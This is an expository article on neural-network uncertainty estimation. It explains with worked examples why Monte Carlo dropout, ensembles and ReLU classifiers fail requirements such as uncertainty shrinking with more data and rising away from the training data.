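# Neural-network uncertainty estimates that fail basic requirements

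## What uncertainty estimators measure and what is expected of them

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that estimates how far a prediction can be trusted. A neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant outputs a probability for each class. A user cannot tell from these probabilities alone whether a photograph would be hard for any examiner to classify or whether the training data contained too few photographs like it. Researchers have built several kinds of estimator to distinguish these situations, and users expect them to meet a few basic requirements, such as that uncertainty shrinks as training data grows. Since 2016, proofs and experiments have shown that the most popular estimators violate at least one of these requirements.

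The field sorts uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes themselves, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could remove it. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with several doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic uncertainty with several doctors who give firm but contradictory diagnoses. The patient gets no clear answer in either case, but the sensible next step differs.

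### Prior, posterior and averaged prediction

The justification for most estimators comes from Bayesian statistics. A prior is a probability distribution over a model's parameters before any data is observed. Bayes' rule reweights each parameter setting by how well it explains the training data, which gives the posterior. The Bayesian prediction is the average of the predictions from all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior.

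A coin with an unknown chance of heads is the simplest example of the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) gives the formulas for any two-way outcome. Under a flat prior, every chance of heads is equally plausible, the averaged prediction is 0.5, and the variance of the unknown chance is 0.083. After one head, the prediction is 2/3 and the variance is 0.056. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the prediction is 0.70 and the variance is about 0.0002. Hardly any epistemic uncertainty remains at that point, but the next flip is still uncertain, and this uncertainty is aleatoric.

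For a network with millions of weights, nobody can compute the average over all weight settings. Practical methods instead use a few settings, called "members", and look at how their predictions differ.

### The entropy decomposition

Turning those differences into a number takes a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is entropy. For a list of class probabilities p it is H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and for two classes it peaks at 1 bit when both have probability 0.5. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the uncertainty of a Bayesian network as follows:

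entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members stands for the aleatoric part, since it is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which member was right. What is left over, the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, stands for the epistemic part. With two members and two classes:

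| Predictions of the two members | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) | 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row. Only the split differs.

Mutual information equals the average amount by which learning the true label would reduce the entropy of the posterior. This makes it a natural guide for active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled next. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 750 points clustered around −4, 0 and 4 and noise that varied along the axis. Mutual information was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where new labels would help most, but total entropy did not distinguish the gaps. After 150 rounds of choosing new points, the network guided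 by mutual information reached a test log-likelihood of −1.79, against −1.92 for the one guided by total entropy (higher is better). On another toy problem, with two-peaked noise, the two guides performed about equally well.

One detail of that work matters for everything that came later. The split was good only when the approximate posterior was good. One setting of their fitting method gave results close to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the gold standard, while other settings, ordinary variational inference among them, did not. (Critics have since found fault with mutual information itself, even given a decent posterior.)

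When the outcome is a quantity rather than a class, variance can measure the uncertainty, and it splits into the same two parts. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' noise variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. If two members predict means of 10 and 14, each with noise variance 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5.

### How four estimators arrive at a number

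Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at every step to weaken the correlations between units and reduce overfitting. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on. Their method runs the same input through the network some 20 times, each time with a different random selection of units off, and uses the spread of the outputs to estimate uncertainty. They interpret each pass as a draw from an approximate posterior. The method takes little compute, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that the dropout rate controls both the strength of the regularisation and the size of the uncertainty, so tuning one changes the other.

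A deep ensemble is several networks, typically five, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Each network reaches a different solution, and their disagreement is used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in 2017 without a Bayesian derivation, though others have since supplied one. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates the variation due to random training from the variation due to having drawn one data set and not another. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the variation from data sampling was on average 11% of the variation from training randomness. The paper counts this in favour of ensembles, since they capture the larger source of variation. It also means that the uncertainty estimate mostly reflects randomness in training, and it is not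 obvious that this must shrink as data accumulates.

Variational Bayesian networks model the posterior more directly. They give every weight a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, which doubles the number of parameters. Training minimises the sum of the expected prediction loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between the weight distributions and the prior (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). At prediction time, the program draws several complete sets of weights from these distributions and compares their predictions. The usual version treats all weights as independent and tends to settle around a single solution, whereas a deep ensemble finds several.

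An evidential network estimates uncertainty in a single pass of a single network. It outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a second-order distribution, meaning a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The parameters work like counts of past observations. For two classes, outputs of 2 and 2 and outputs of 200 and 200 both average to (0.5, 0.5), but the variance around that average is 0.05 for the small counts and 0.0006 for the large ones. The version that Sensoy and colleagues published in 2018 reads epistemic uncertainty from the total count, with a lower total meaning higher uncertainty. However, these counts are outputs of a trained function, not tallies of actual observations.

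### The elementary requirements

Data sets don't include the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty for each example. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the fact that the correct amount depends on the prior, and people may reasonably choose different priors. They therefore don't score the estimate numerically and check only whether it rises or falls as it should. Most requirements in this field also concern the direction of change.

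The least controversial requirement is that epistemic uncertainty must not grow when training data grows. Fellaji and colleagues call this the data-related principle and defend it with a labelling scenario. A system finds that its epistemic uncertainty about an unlabelled example is below a threshold, so it discards the example as not worth an expert's time. Later, with more training data, the same system rates the same example above the threshold. This is wrong because a model with more data should have less to gain from that label.

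Even exact Bayesian inference doesn't meet the requirement for every data set. Suppose the prior for a coin puts the average chance of heads at one in ten (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9). Its variance is 0.0082. A head, which is unlikely under this prior, raises the variance to 0.0124, while a tail lowers it to 0.0069. Weighted by the prior probability of each result, the average variance after one flip is 0.0074, lower than at the start. The requirement should therefore apply to the average over possible new data, and Fellaji and colleagues prove this version for mutual information.

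With unlimited data, epistemic uncertainty about a model's parameters should vanish. Gillis and Trappenberg give the standard reason, which is that the posterior concentrates, but it does so only within the chosen family of models. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also counts the error from a wrong model family as epistemic, and that error remains even with infinite data and perfect training. For example, when a straight line is fitted to more and more points on a curve, the uncertainty about its slope goes to zero but the line is still wrong, so an estimate near zero doesn't show that the model is right.

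Uncertainty should also rise as inputs move away from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates this with networks fitted to a noisy sine wave on a limited interval, whose error bars ought to widen outside it. This behaviour accounts for much of the practical appeal of these methods, because a warning is most useful when an input is out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. How fast uncertainty should rise, and in which directions, depends on prior assumptions. Heiss and colleagues note that confident extrapolation in some directions may be justified if the true relation is known to be linear.

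Aleatoric uncertainty should not change when more data of the same kind arrives, though it may shrink when new features are added. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Some houses with identical entries sell in that time and others don't. More such records will not change that, but adding a column for location may explain much of the difference. Gillis and Trappenberg go further and call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the choice of features and model family.

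An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can correctly change as data arrive, even though the noise itself stays the same. With a flat prior on a coin's probability of heads, the total entropy before any flips is 1 bit, the mean entropy (the aleatoric estimate) is 0.721 bits and the mutual information is 0.279 bits. As flips accumulate, the mean entropy rises towards 1 if the coin is fair and falls towards 0 if it always lands heads. It stays at 0.721 only when averaged over all the coins the prior allows. Drift in the aleatoric estimate on one small data set therefore doesn't prove a fault, but systematic drift across many data sets would.

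The most disputed requirement concerns the model's flexibility. Fellaji and colleagues propose, as their model-related principle, that epistemic uncertainty must not fall when the model becomes more flexible. Intuitively, a bigger family contains more candidates that fit the same data, so the posterior should be more spread out. But mutual information obeys this rule only on average over all the smaller models obtained by freezing the extra parameters, weighted by the posterior. Fellaji and colleagues concede that this average is of little interest when comparing a model with one particular smaller model.

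The rule can fail for a particular pair of models. Suppose a box prints "heads" or "tails" repeatedly, and a switch inside it is on with probability 0.9. If the switch is on, the box picks a word at random each time. If it is off, the box always prints the same word, which is equally likely to be either one. The mutual information is 0.1 bits for the full model, but fixing the switch at "off" gives a simpler model with a mutual information of 1 bit. Both values are exact, so the flexibility requirement is at best an expectation about typical cases.

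### A benchmark that behaves

There is at least one family of models in which these matters reduce to algebra. Bayesian linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of d features of the input, plus noise. Give every weight an independent bell-shaped prior with mean zero and variance s0², let the noise have a known variance s², and choose features that are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. Precision, meaning one divided by the variance, starts at 1/s0² for each weight and gains about 1/s² with every data point. After N points the variance of a weight is therefore 1/(1/s0² + N/s²). A prediction collects the uncertainty of all d weights, so the average epistemic variance is

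d / (1/s0² + N/s²)

which is the formula Fellaji and colleagues give. Set both variances to 1. Ten parameters and 90 data points yield 10/91, or 0.11. Doubling the parameters to 20 doubles the result to 0.22. Going back to ten parameters but raising the data to 990 points brings it down to 0.010. More data lowers the number, a larger model raises it, and in the limit of unlimited data it goes to zero. The aleatoric part is s² throughout.

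The formula does not depend on the observed outcomes. For this model, uncertainty therefore shrinks with every new data set, not just on average, but it also does not reflect how poorly the model fits. Data from a straight line and data from a wild curve produce the same value. The formula is also an average over inputs. At a particular input, the sum of the squared features replaces d. If the features include x itself, the variance grows with the square of the distance from the origin, but if they are all sines and cosines, it never exceeds a fixed limit. Even though this model meets the data and flexibility requirements exactly, its uncertainty rises away from the data only if its designer chose features that make it rise.

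Neural networks have no comparable formula. Their training ends in one of many local optima, and which one depends partly on chance. Whether they behave like the regression has to be tested by experiment.

### Why calibration cannot stand in for these checks

In machine learning, calibration is a well-established test of whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all predictions to which a classifier assigns 80% probability, about 80% should be correct. A good calibration score alone does not show that a model's uncertainty estimates are adequate.

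A calibration score cannot detect differences in mutual information, because it is computed from the averaged prediction. In the two-member table, that prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so the score is the same whether the mutual information is 0.531 or 0. Valdenegro-Toro describes a plainer, degenerate case, in which a classifier is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every prediction. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which predictions are wrong. It would still assign 80% confidence far from the training data. Ordinary test sets would not expose this because, as Grefsrud and colleagues observe, points that resemble the training data dominate any score computed over the whole set.

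Valdenegro-Toro nonetheless expects epistemic uncertainty to give the probability that a prediction is correct. This conflates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who knows a coin is fair has no epistemic uncertainty about the coin, but still has only a 50% chance of guessing the next flip correctly.

Grefsrud and colleagues tested six classifiers on synthetic two-class problems: a deep ensemble, a variant of it with a modified training loss, an evidential network, Monte Carlo dropout and two classical Bayesian methods. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the four neural methods gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of data far from the training set. The study covers only three data sets, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising, but a single case is enough to show that reasonable calibration does not guarantee uncertainties that reflect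 a lack of data.

With very little data, the two aims can conflict. The frequentist ideal behind calibration is an estimate that is right on average over repeated experiments. For a coin's chance of heads, that estimate is the observed share of heads. Grefsrud and colleagues show that this corresponds to an extreme prior, under which a single flip that lands heads gives a predicted probability of 1 and a variance of 0. A more cautious estimate after one flip requires some bias towards 0.5.

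Recalibrating a finished model does not close the gap either. Temperature scaling, the common method, uses one constant, chosen on held-out data, to make all predicted probabilities more or less extreme. Heiss and colleagues object that such methods leave the ranking of inputs by uncertainty unchanged, so a model that is overconfident far from the training data and underconfident near it stays that way. Their own method, JUCAL, fits two constants to an ensemble, one for the noise each member predicts and one for the disagreement between members. In tests on text classification, five-member ensembles with JUCAL could beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50 members on log-likelihood. JUCAL improves the balance between the two parts, but its constants still come from matching predicted probabilities to outcomes for one fixed training set. This matching cannot show how much the members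 would have disagreed if the training set had been ten times larger.

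## Dropout uncertainty that does not shrink with more data (2015 to 2018)

Monte Carlo dropout was the first popular estimator found to fall short of these requirements. The spread of its predictions need not shrink, let alone vanish, as the training set grows without limit. This was awkward because the method had a Bayesian derivation, and a Bayesian posterior narrows, at least on average, as observations accumulate.

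### The case for dropout as Bayesian inference

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that ordinary dropout training was already a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Their argument relies on variational inference, which replaces a posterior that nobody can compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. It goes roughly like this:

1. Put a normal prior on the network's weights. The exact posterior is then well defined but out of reach.
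2. Choose the simpler family. Take a fixed table of weights and flip a coin for each unit. With probability q (the keep rate) the unit stays, and otherwise all its outgoing weights become zero. The weights in the table are adjustable, and the coins supply the randomness.
3. Look for the table that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the true posterior. Standard algebra turns the divergence into a sum of two terms: the expected prediction loss under random coin flips, and the divergence from the prior.
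4. Estimate the expected loss with one random set of coin flips per training example. Dropout training does this anyway.
5. Approximate the divergence from the prior by a multiple of the sum of squared weights. This is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers commonly add.

The result is the ordinary dropout objective. On this reading, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay already has an approximate posterior. The uncertainty of a prediction is the variance of the outputs over repeated passes, plus a constant for the assumed noise.

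The method spread largely because, unlike variational Bayesian networks, it required no extra parameters or changes to training. Its repeated passes could also run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani's demonstrations made its uncertainty estimates look plausible, too. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested a prediction far beyond the last measurement. With dropout off, the network predicted a senseless value with high confidence. Turning dropout on did not improve the prediction, but it produced a wide spread of values.

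Astronomers still use dropout to estimate uncertainty. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) adds dropout to an image-style network and sets the dropout rate to 12.5% because that rate gave the highest accuracy in a grid search. But accuracy does not indicate how wide the spread of predictions should be.

### The duplicate-data lemma

In a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Ian Osband objected that the dropout distribution does not concentrate as data accumulates. Two years later, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer formalized the objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a lemma stating that copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged.

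The proof is short. Dropout training looks for the weights that minimise

average over training examples and coin flips of (loss + regulariser)

where the regulariser is a penalty such as weight decay. If each example appears k times in a data set k times as large, this average does not change, whatever the weights. The minimum is therefore in the same place, and training arrives at the same weights. The coin flips come from a coin whose bias the user fixed in advance. Identical weights and identical coins produce an identical spread.

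Under exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, uncertainty typically shrinks with more data. With a flat prior, the variance for a coin's chance of heads is 0.017 after 7 heads in 10 flips and about 0.0002 after 700 heads in 1,000. Dropout training responds only to averages such as the share of heads, which is 70% in both cases.

The lemma assumes a fixed dropout rate and a regulariser that does not depend on the number of examples. It also assumes that training reaches the minimum, and the same one each time if there are several. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and nobody duplicates a dataset on purpose, but ordinary data collection has nearly the same effect. Two large samples from one source have nearly the same average loss, so going from 10,000 examples to 20,000 hardly moves the minimum, and dropout has no other mechanism that would narrow the spread.

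### A network with one unit

The smallest possible case shows what the spread responds to instead. Let a network consist of one unit with weight w, so that it outputs w with probability q and 0 otherwise. Train it on the target y with squared loss and no regulariser. The average loss is

q(w − y)² + (1 − q)y²

The second term does not depend on w, so the best weight is w = y. The trained network outputs y with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its output has mean qy and standard deviation y·√(q(1 − q)).

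At a keep rate of 0.85 and a target of 10, the mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 3.57. For a target of 1, the standard deviation is 0.357. These values are the same whether the network trains on one example or a million. The uncertainty is also ten times greater for the larger target, which is unjustified when both targets have the same amount of evidence. Subtracting 10 from every target of 10 before training would reduce the uncertainty to zero.

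Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's analysis to K units whose outputs add up. With y now the average target, the variance becomes

K·q(1 − q)·y² / (Kq + 1 − q)²

The formula's variance depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the predicted value, but again not on the amount of data. Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with 500 units and 3,200 noisy targets that averaged 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it had a standard deviation of 10. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 had a much larger effect, increasing the measured variances to 0.214 and 0.249. The textbook variance of an average over 3,200 targets is 0.0003 with the weaker noise and 0.031 with the stronger, a hundredfold difference, whereas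 the measured dropout variances differed by less than a third at either dropout rate.

Verdoja and Kyrki also trained a larger, non-linear network on noisy data whose average was 0.5 everywhere. When the last layer had a bias term (a constant added to the output, which dropout never switches off), training put the whole prediction into the bias and set the weights to zero, and the uncertainty disappeared. Without the bias term, on the same data, the uncertainty was constant across inputs and grew with the dropout rate. On other curves the uncertainty rose and fell with the height of the curve, so they suggest confining dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely. None of these experiments varied the number of training examples, so their evidence that the uncertainty does not depend on the amount of data is the formula for the simple network and the lemma.

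### Scaling the regulariser and learning the dropout rate

The lemma's assumptions suggest two repairs. Either the regulariser or the dropout rate could depend on the number of examples, N.

Gal and Ghahramani's derivation already included a regulariser of this kind. Its weight-decay coefficient is λ = q·l²/(2τN), where τ is the precision of the noise and l is a constant that sets the width of the prior. Doubling N should therefore halve λ. A user who leaves λ unchanged implicitly halves τ, which doubles the assumed noise variance. Exact Bayesian regression would not give a narrower posterior in that case either, since twice as many observations with twice the noise variance carry the same information. A defender of dropout can therefore answer that the lemma describes careless use of the method rather than a fault in it.

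That defence is correct about the lemma, but scaling the regulariser does not make the spread shrink. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), works out dropout for linear regression with a properly scaled regulariser, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. For a single unit and N examples with the same target y, its solution reduces to w = y·N/(N + 1). The standard deviation is still w·√(q(1 − q)). Without a regulariser it did not change with N, but with the correct one it violates the data-related principle outright by growing with N, because the weakening penalty lets the weight rise towards y.

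Adjusting the dropout rate is the more promising fix. Step 5 of the derivation leaves out the entropy of the coin flips, which is constant when the rate is fixed. This term pulls the rate towards 0.5, but its weight relative to the loss falls as 1/N, so with more data the loss pushes the rate down. The same chapter proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate goes to zero with unlimited data, and the approximate posterior then correctly collapses to a single point.

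The table gives the standard deviation of the one-unit network's output for a target of 1. The learned rate is the one that minimises the thesis's objective.

| Examples | Dropout rate fixed at 0.15, scaled regulariser | Learned dropout rate | Exact Bayesian answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.248 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.093 | 0.302 |
| 100 | 0.354 | below 0.0000000001 | 0.100 |

Learning the dropout rate makes the standard deviation shrink with more data, but too quickly. The exact standard deviation falls as one over the square root of N + 1, while the learned one falls exponentially and is practically zero after 100 examples. The learned one also still depends on the target. With a target of 10, the learned dropout rate is almost zero after a single example.

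Finding the best dropout rate by trial and error means training a large network repeatedly, and an agent that keeps collecting data would have to start over each time. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall made the rate learnable along with the weights. They acknowledged that a fixed rate is a degeneracy, since a network could then lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and small weights cannot fit the data. They also thanked Osband for discussions that led to the work. Standard dropout uses coin flips, which jump between 0 and 1 and so have no slope for training to follow. Concrete Dropout replaces each flip with a random number that is usually close to 0 or 1 but varies smoothly with the dropout rate.

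Gal and colleagues tested the method on points scattered around a straight line, with noise of standard deviation 1. The learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method matched the 98.6% accuracy of hand-tuned dropout, and the rates in the first two layers went to zero as the training set grew. An agent learning to balance a pendulum on a cart also became less uncertain with experience and earned the same reward as an earlier agent with a hand-picked rate of 0.1.

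In the thesis's version of the straight-line experiment, the plotted epistemic standard deviation falls from roughly 1.1 to 0.6. Bayesian regression with just a slope and an intercept would reach about 0.014 after 10,000 points. A network with three layers of 1,024 units is far more flexible than a line and may justifiably be less certain, but a factor of about forty is hard to explain by flexibility alone. The learned uncertainty fell too slowly here and too fast in the one-unit case. Both results fit Osband and colleagues' reservation that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or on its error relative to exact inference.

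The thesis had also reported mixed results from tuning the dropout rate. In one setting, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the variational objective than no dropout, even though no dropout gave better predictions on test data. The conflict disappeared with a thousand times more data. One explanation Gal considers is that the dropout rate might be part of the model rather than the approximation, in which case changing the rate changes the posterior being approximated.

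Learned dropout rates did not become the norm. The 2023 tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* still presents the rate as a fixed value that the user chooses.

### Whether the method is Bayesian at all

A second criticism concerned the derivation itself. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) point out in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the Kullback–Leibler divergence in step 3 is undefined. It exists only if the approximation gives zero probability to anything that has zero probability under the posterior. With finitely many coins, the dropout distribution puts all its probability on finitely many weight settings, but a normal prior gives each of those settings zero probability, and so does the posterior.

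The original work got around this by, for example, blurring each point slightly or restricting the prior to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same objective in the limit, provided one subtracts a constant that grows to infinity. They call the result the quasi-KL divergence. Dropout training therefore optimises a definite objective, with the same gradients that Gal and Ghahramani used. But unlike the ordinary variational objective, it is not a lower bound on how well the model explains the data, a property that makes variational inference useful for choosing settings. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why users have had to find the prior's settings by grid search.

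Gaussian dropout, a variant that multiplies units by normally distributed noise, receives harsher criticism. Its prior has infinite total probability around zero, and for standard networks the resulting posterior is not a probability distribution. The variant can still predict well, but Bayesian inference does not explain why.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it is not. They were writing for medical imaging, where the method was popular. They built a curve from ten bumps of random height, added noise, and fitted the heights by several methods. In this problem the exact posterior is a known normal distribution. Dropout on ten weights yields 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves, and none of them was the true one, so dropout gave the true curve probability zero. Its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for variational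 approximations with normal distributions.

Requiring a nonzero probability for the true curve is a very strict test, which even a thousand curves packed tightly around the true one would fail. The positions of the 1,024 curves are a more serious problem. Each is the fitted curve with some of its bumps deleted, so their positions follow from how dropout works and have nothing to do with which curves the data have ruled out.

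Le Folgoc and colleagues instead interpret dropout as a change to the model. Every weight gets an on/off switch, with a prior probability of being on. Bayesian inference would update that probability using the data, but dropout draws the switches from the prior even after training. This also explains the duplicate-data lemma, because the switches are the only random part of the method and their distribution doesn't depend on the data.

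Gal's thesis, which argued for a Bayesian interpretation of dropout, had already come close to the same point. Under a prior that sets some weights to exactly zero, the approximate posterior looks much like dropout, except that the probability of dropping a weight depends on the data. The two sides therefore agree more than their papers' titles suggest. A version of dropout does have a respectable Bayesian interpretation, but it isn't the usual one with a fixed rate. Whether to call the usual version "Bayesian" is partly a matter of definition, but its spread doesn't shrink with more data either way.

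### Randomized prior functions

Osband and colleagues' own remedy uses an ensemble instead of dropout. They had reinforcement learning in mind, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and will not explore without a good sense of what it doesn't know.

Ordinary ensembles have a different weakness, which is that their members can agree without evidence. Suppose an agent has visited a hundred situations and received no reward in any of them. Every member of its ensemble trains on a hundred zeros, and the easiest function to learn is zero everywhere. The members may then agree that situations the agent has never seen are worthless too. Training each member on a different random resample of the data (a bootstrap) does not help, since every resample is also all zeros. The random starting weights may leave some disagreement, but nobody chose those weights to express a belief about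 unseen situations.

The remedy is to give every member a belief that training cannot erase. For each member, the algorithm

1. creates a trainable network with random starting weights,
2. makes a noisy copy of the data, by adding noise to the targets or by resampling,
3. draws a second random network, the prior function, and freezes it, and
4. trains the first network so that the *sum* of the two fits the noisy data.

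Each member's prediction is the sum of the outputs of a trainable network and a frozen one, which serves as the prior function. The trainable network learns to compensate for the frozen one where data is plentiful, so the members' predictions agree there. Training does not force this compensation in regions without data, so the differences between the prior functions remain in the predictions.

Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normal noise and a normal prior, this procedure yields exact draws from the posterior if the penalty on the trainable weights equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The one-unit setting without dropout shows why. Let both variances be 1. A member adds independent noise to each of N targets, draws a prior weight v, and ends up with a total weight of (sum of noisy targets + v)/(N + 1). The noise contributes N to the variance of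 the numerator and v contributes 1, so the variance of the total weight is (N + 1)/(N + 1)² = 1/(N + 1), which matches the exact answer in the last column of the table above.

Leaving out v changes the variance to N/(N + 1)². The variance is then 0 with no data, when it should be largest, and rises to 0.25 after the first example. With v included, the procedure also passes the duplicate-data test, because each copy of an example gets its own noise and the variance falls as copies are added.

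The proof does not extend to deep networks, so Osband and colleagues ran experiments. One used a grid of N rows in which only one of 2ᴺ policies reaches the reward and each step towards it gives a small negative reward. Random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts. They compared ensembles of 20 members on grids of up to 60 rows, and only the ensemble with prior functions handled the large ones. Its learning time grew roughly as N³. Dropout did poorly, as did an ensemble trained with a penalty that pulled its members towards their random starting weights, although this is mathematically equivalent to a prior function in the linear case. Osband and colleagues suspect that such a penalty has little effect on a large network's outputs. In a harder task, swinging a pendulum upright from a hanging position, the ensemble with prior functions was the only method that ever achieved a positive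 score.

These tests measure exploration, not the accuracy of the uncertainty itself, and Osband and colleagues describe their linear results as sanity checks. The method also takes as much computation as training a whole ensemble, whereas dropout was attractive because it took little. Users still have to choose the prior functions. Results in the grid experiments and in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* depended heavily on the size of these functions' outputs, and Osband and colleagues left open what kind of prior function suits a given problem.

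## Uncertainty that fails to rise away from the training data (2019 to 2025)

Prior functions keep the members of an ensemble disagreeing where there is no data. Ordinary networks have no such component. Around 2019, researchers began to prove how this affects the networks' uncertainty in two places where it should be high: far outside the training data and in gaps within it.

### Confidence far outside the data

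Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a classifier becomes almost fully confident about nearly any input if one multiplies the input by a large enough number. The proof has four steps:

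1. Every ReLU is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many patterns, so they divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it later. After finitely many crossings it enters a last region and stays there.
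3. In that region, every class score is a constant plus a slope times α. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of every other class, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
4. The classifier converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on differences between scores. As the lead grows, the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

The theorem assumes only that no two classes have the same linear part in a region. Hein and colleagues consider this assumption very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

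In a two-class example, suppose the scores in the last region are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. The first class's lead is the difference, 0.2α − 1, and its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−lead)). The last column shows the result of temperature scaling, which here divides the scores by 5 before converting them to probabilities.

| Scale α | Lead of class 1 | Probability of class 1 | With temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
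| 1 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.86 |
| 250 | 49 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |

Temperature scaling only postpones the problem, because a growing number divided by a constant still grows.

In practice it doesn't take much scaling. Hein and colleagues fed random noise to trained image classifiers and found the smallest factor by which they had to multiply it for the network to be 99.9% confident. The median was 1.5 for classifiers trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for those trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images, because pixel brightness has a maximum and scaling can exceed it. But when they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of them still received more than 95% confidence on every data set.

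Their countermeasure was to train on noise as well. The network learns to give all classes equal probability on noise images, and also on the nearby images where its confidence is highest. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on such worst-case noise from 100% to 11%, close to the ideal 10% for ten classes, without reducing accuracy. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, average confidence was 76.4% both before and after. The network had learned to recognise noise, but not unfamiliar images in general. It also remained a ReLU network, so multiplying an input by a large enough factor still made it confident.

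The theorem is about the total uncertainty of one network, but it also has a consequence for ensembles. Far enough from the training data, each member puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the members' average entropy goes to zero and the only uncertainty left is the disagreement between them. If five members split three to two between two classes, the mutual information, which measures this disagreement, is 0.97 bits. If all five predict the same class, it is zero, however far the input is from the training data.

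Putting a distribution on the weights removes the certainty, at least for two classes. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that it is enough to do this for the last layer. They used the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights whose width comes from the curvature of the loss. A steep loss means that the data determine a weight well, so its distribution is narrow. The method needs no retraining and leaves the boundary between the two classes where it was. To a good approximation, averaging over the weights replaces the lead m by

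m / √(1 + πv/8)

where v is the variance of the lead. Far out, m grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α², so the ratio settles at a constant. If the lead in the example has a standard deviation of 0.2α, the probability levels off at 0.83 instead of 1.

That ceiling depends on how uncertain the weights are, which brings two of the elementary requirements into conflict. A hundred times more data typically cuts their standard deviation to a tenth. The ceiling in the example then rises from 0.83 to more than 0.999999, and the model is again overconfident far from the data. As with a straight line fitted to a curve, this happens because the posterior treats the model family as certain, and this family makes the score linear far from the data.

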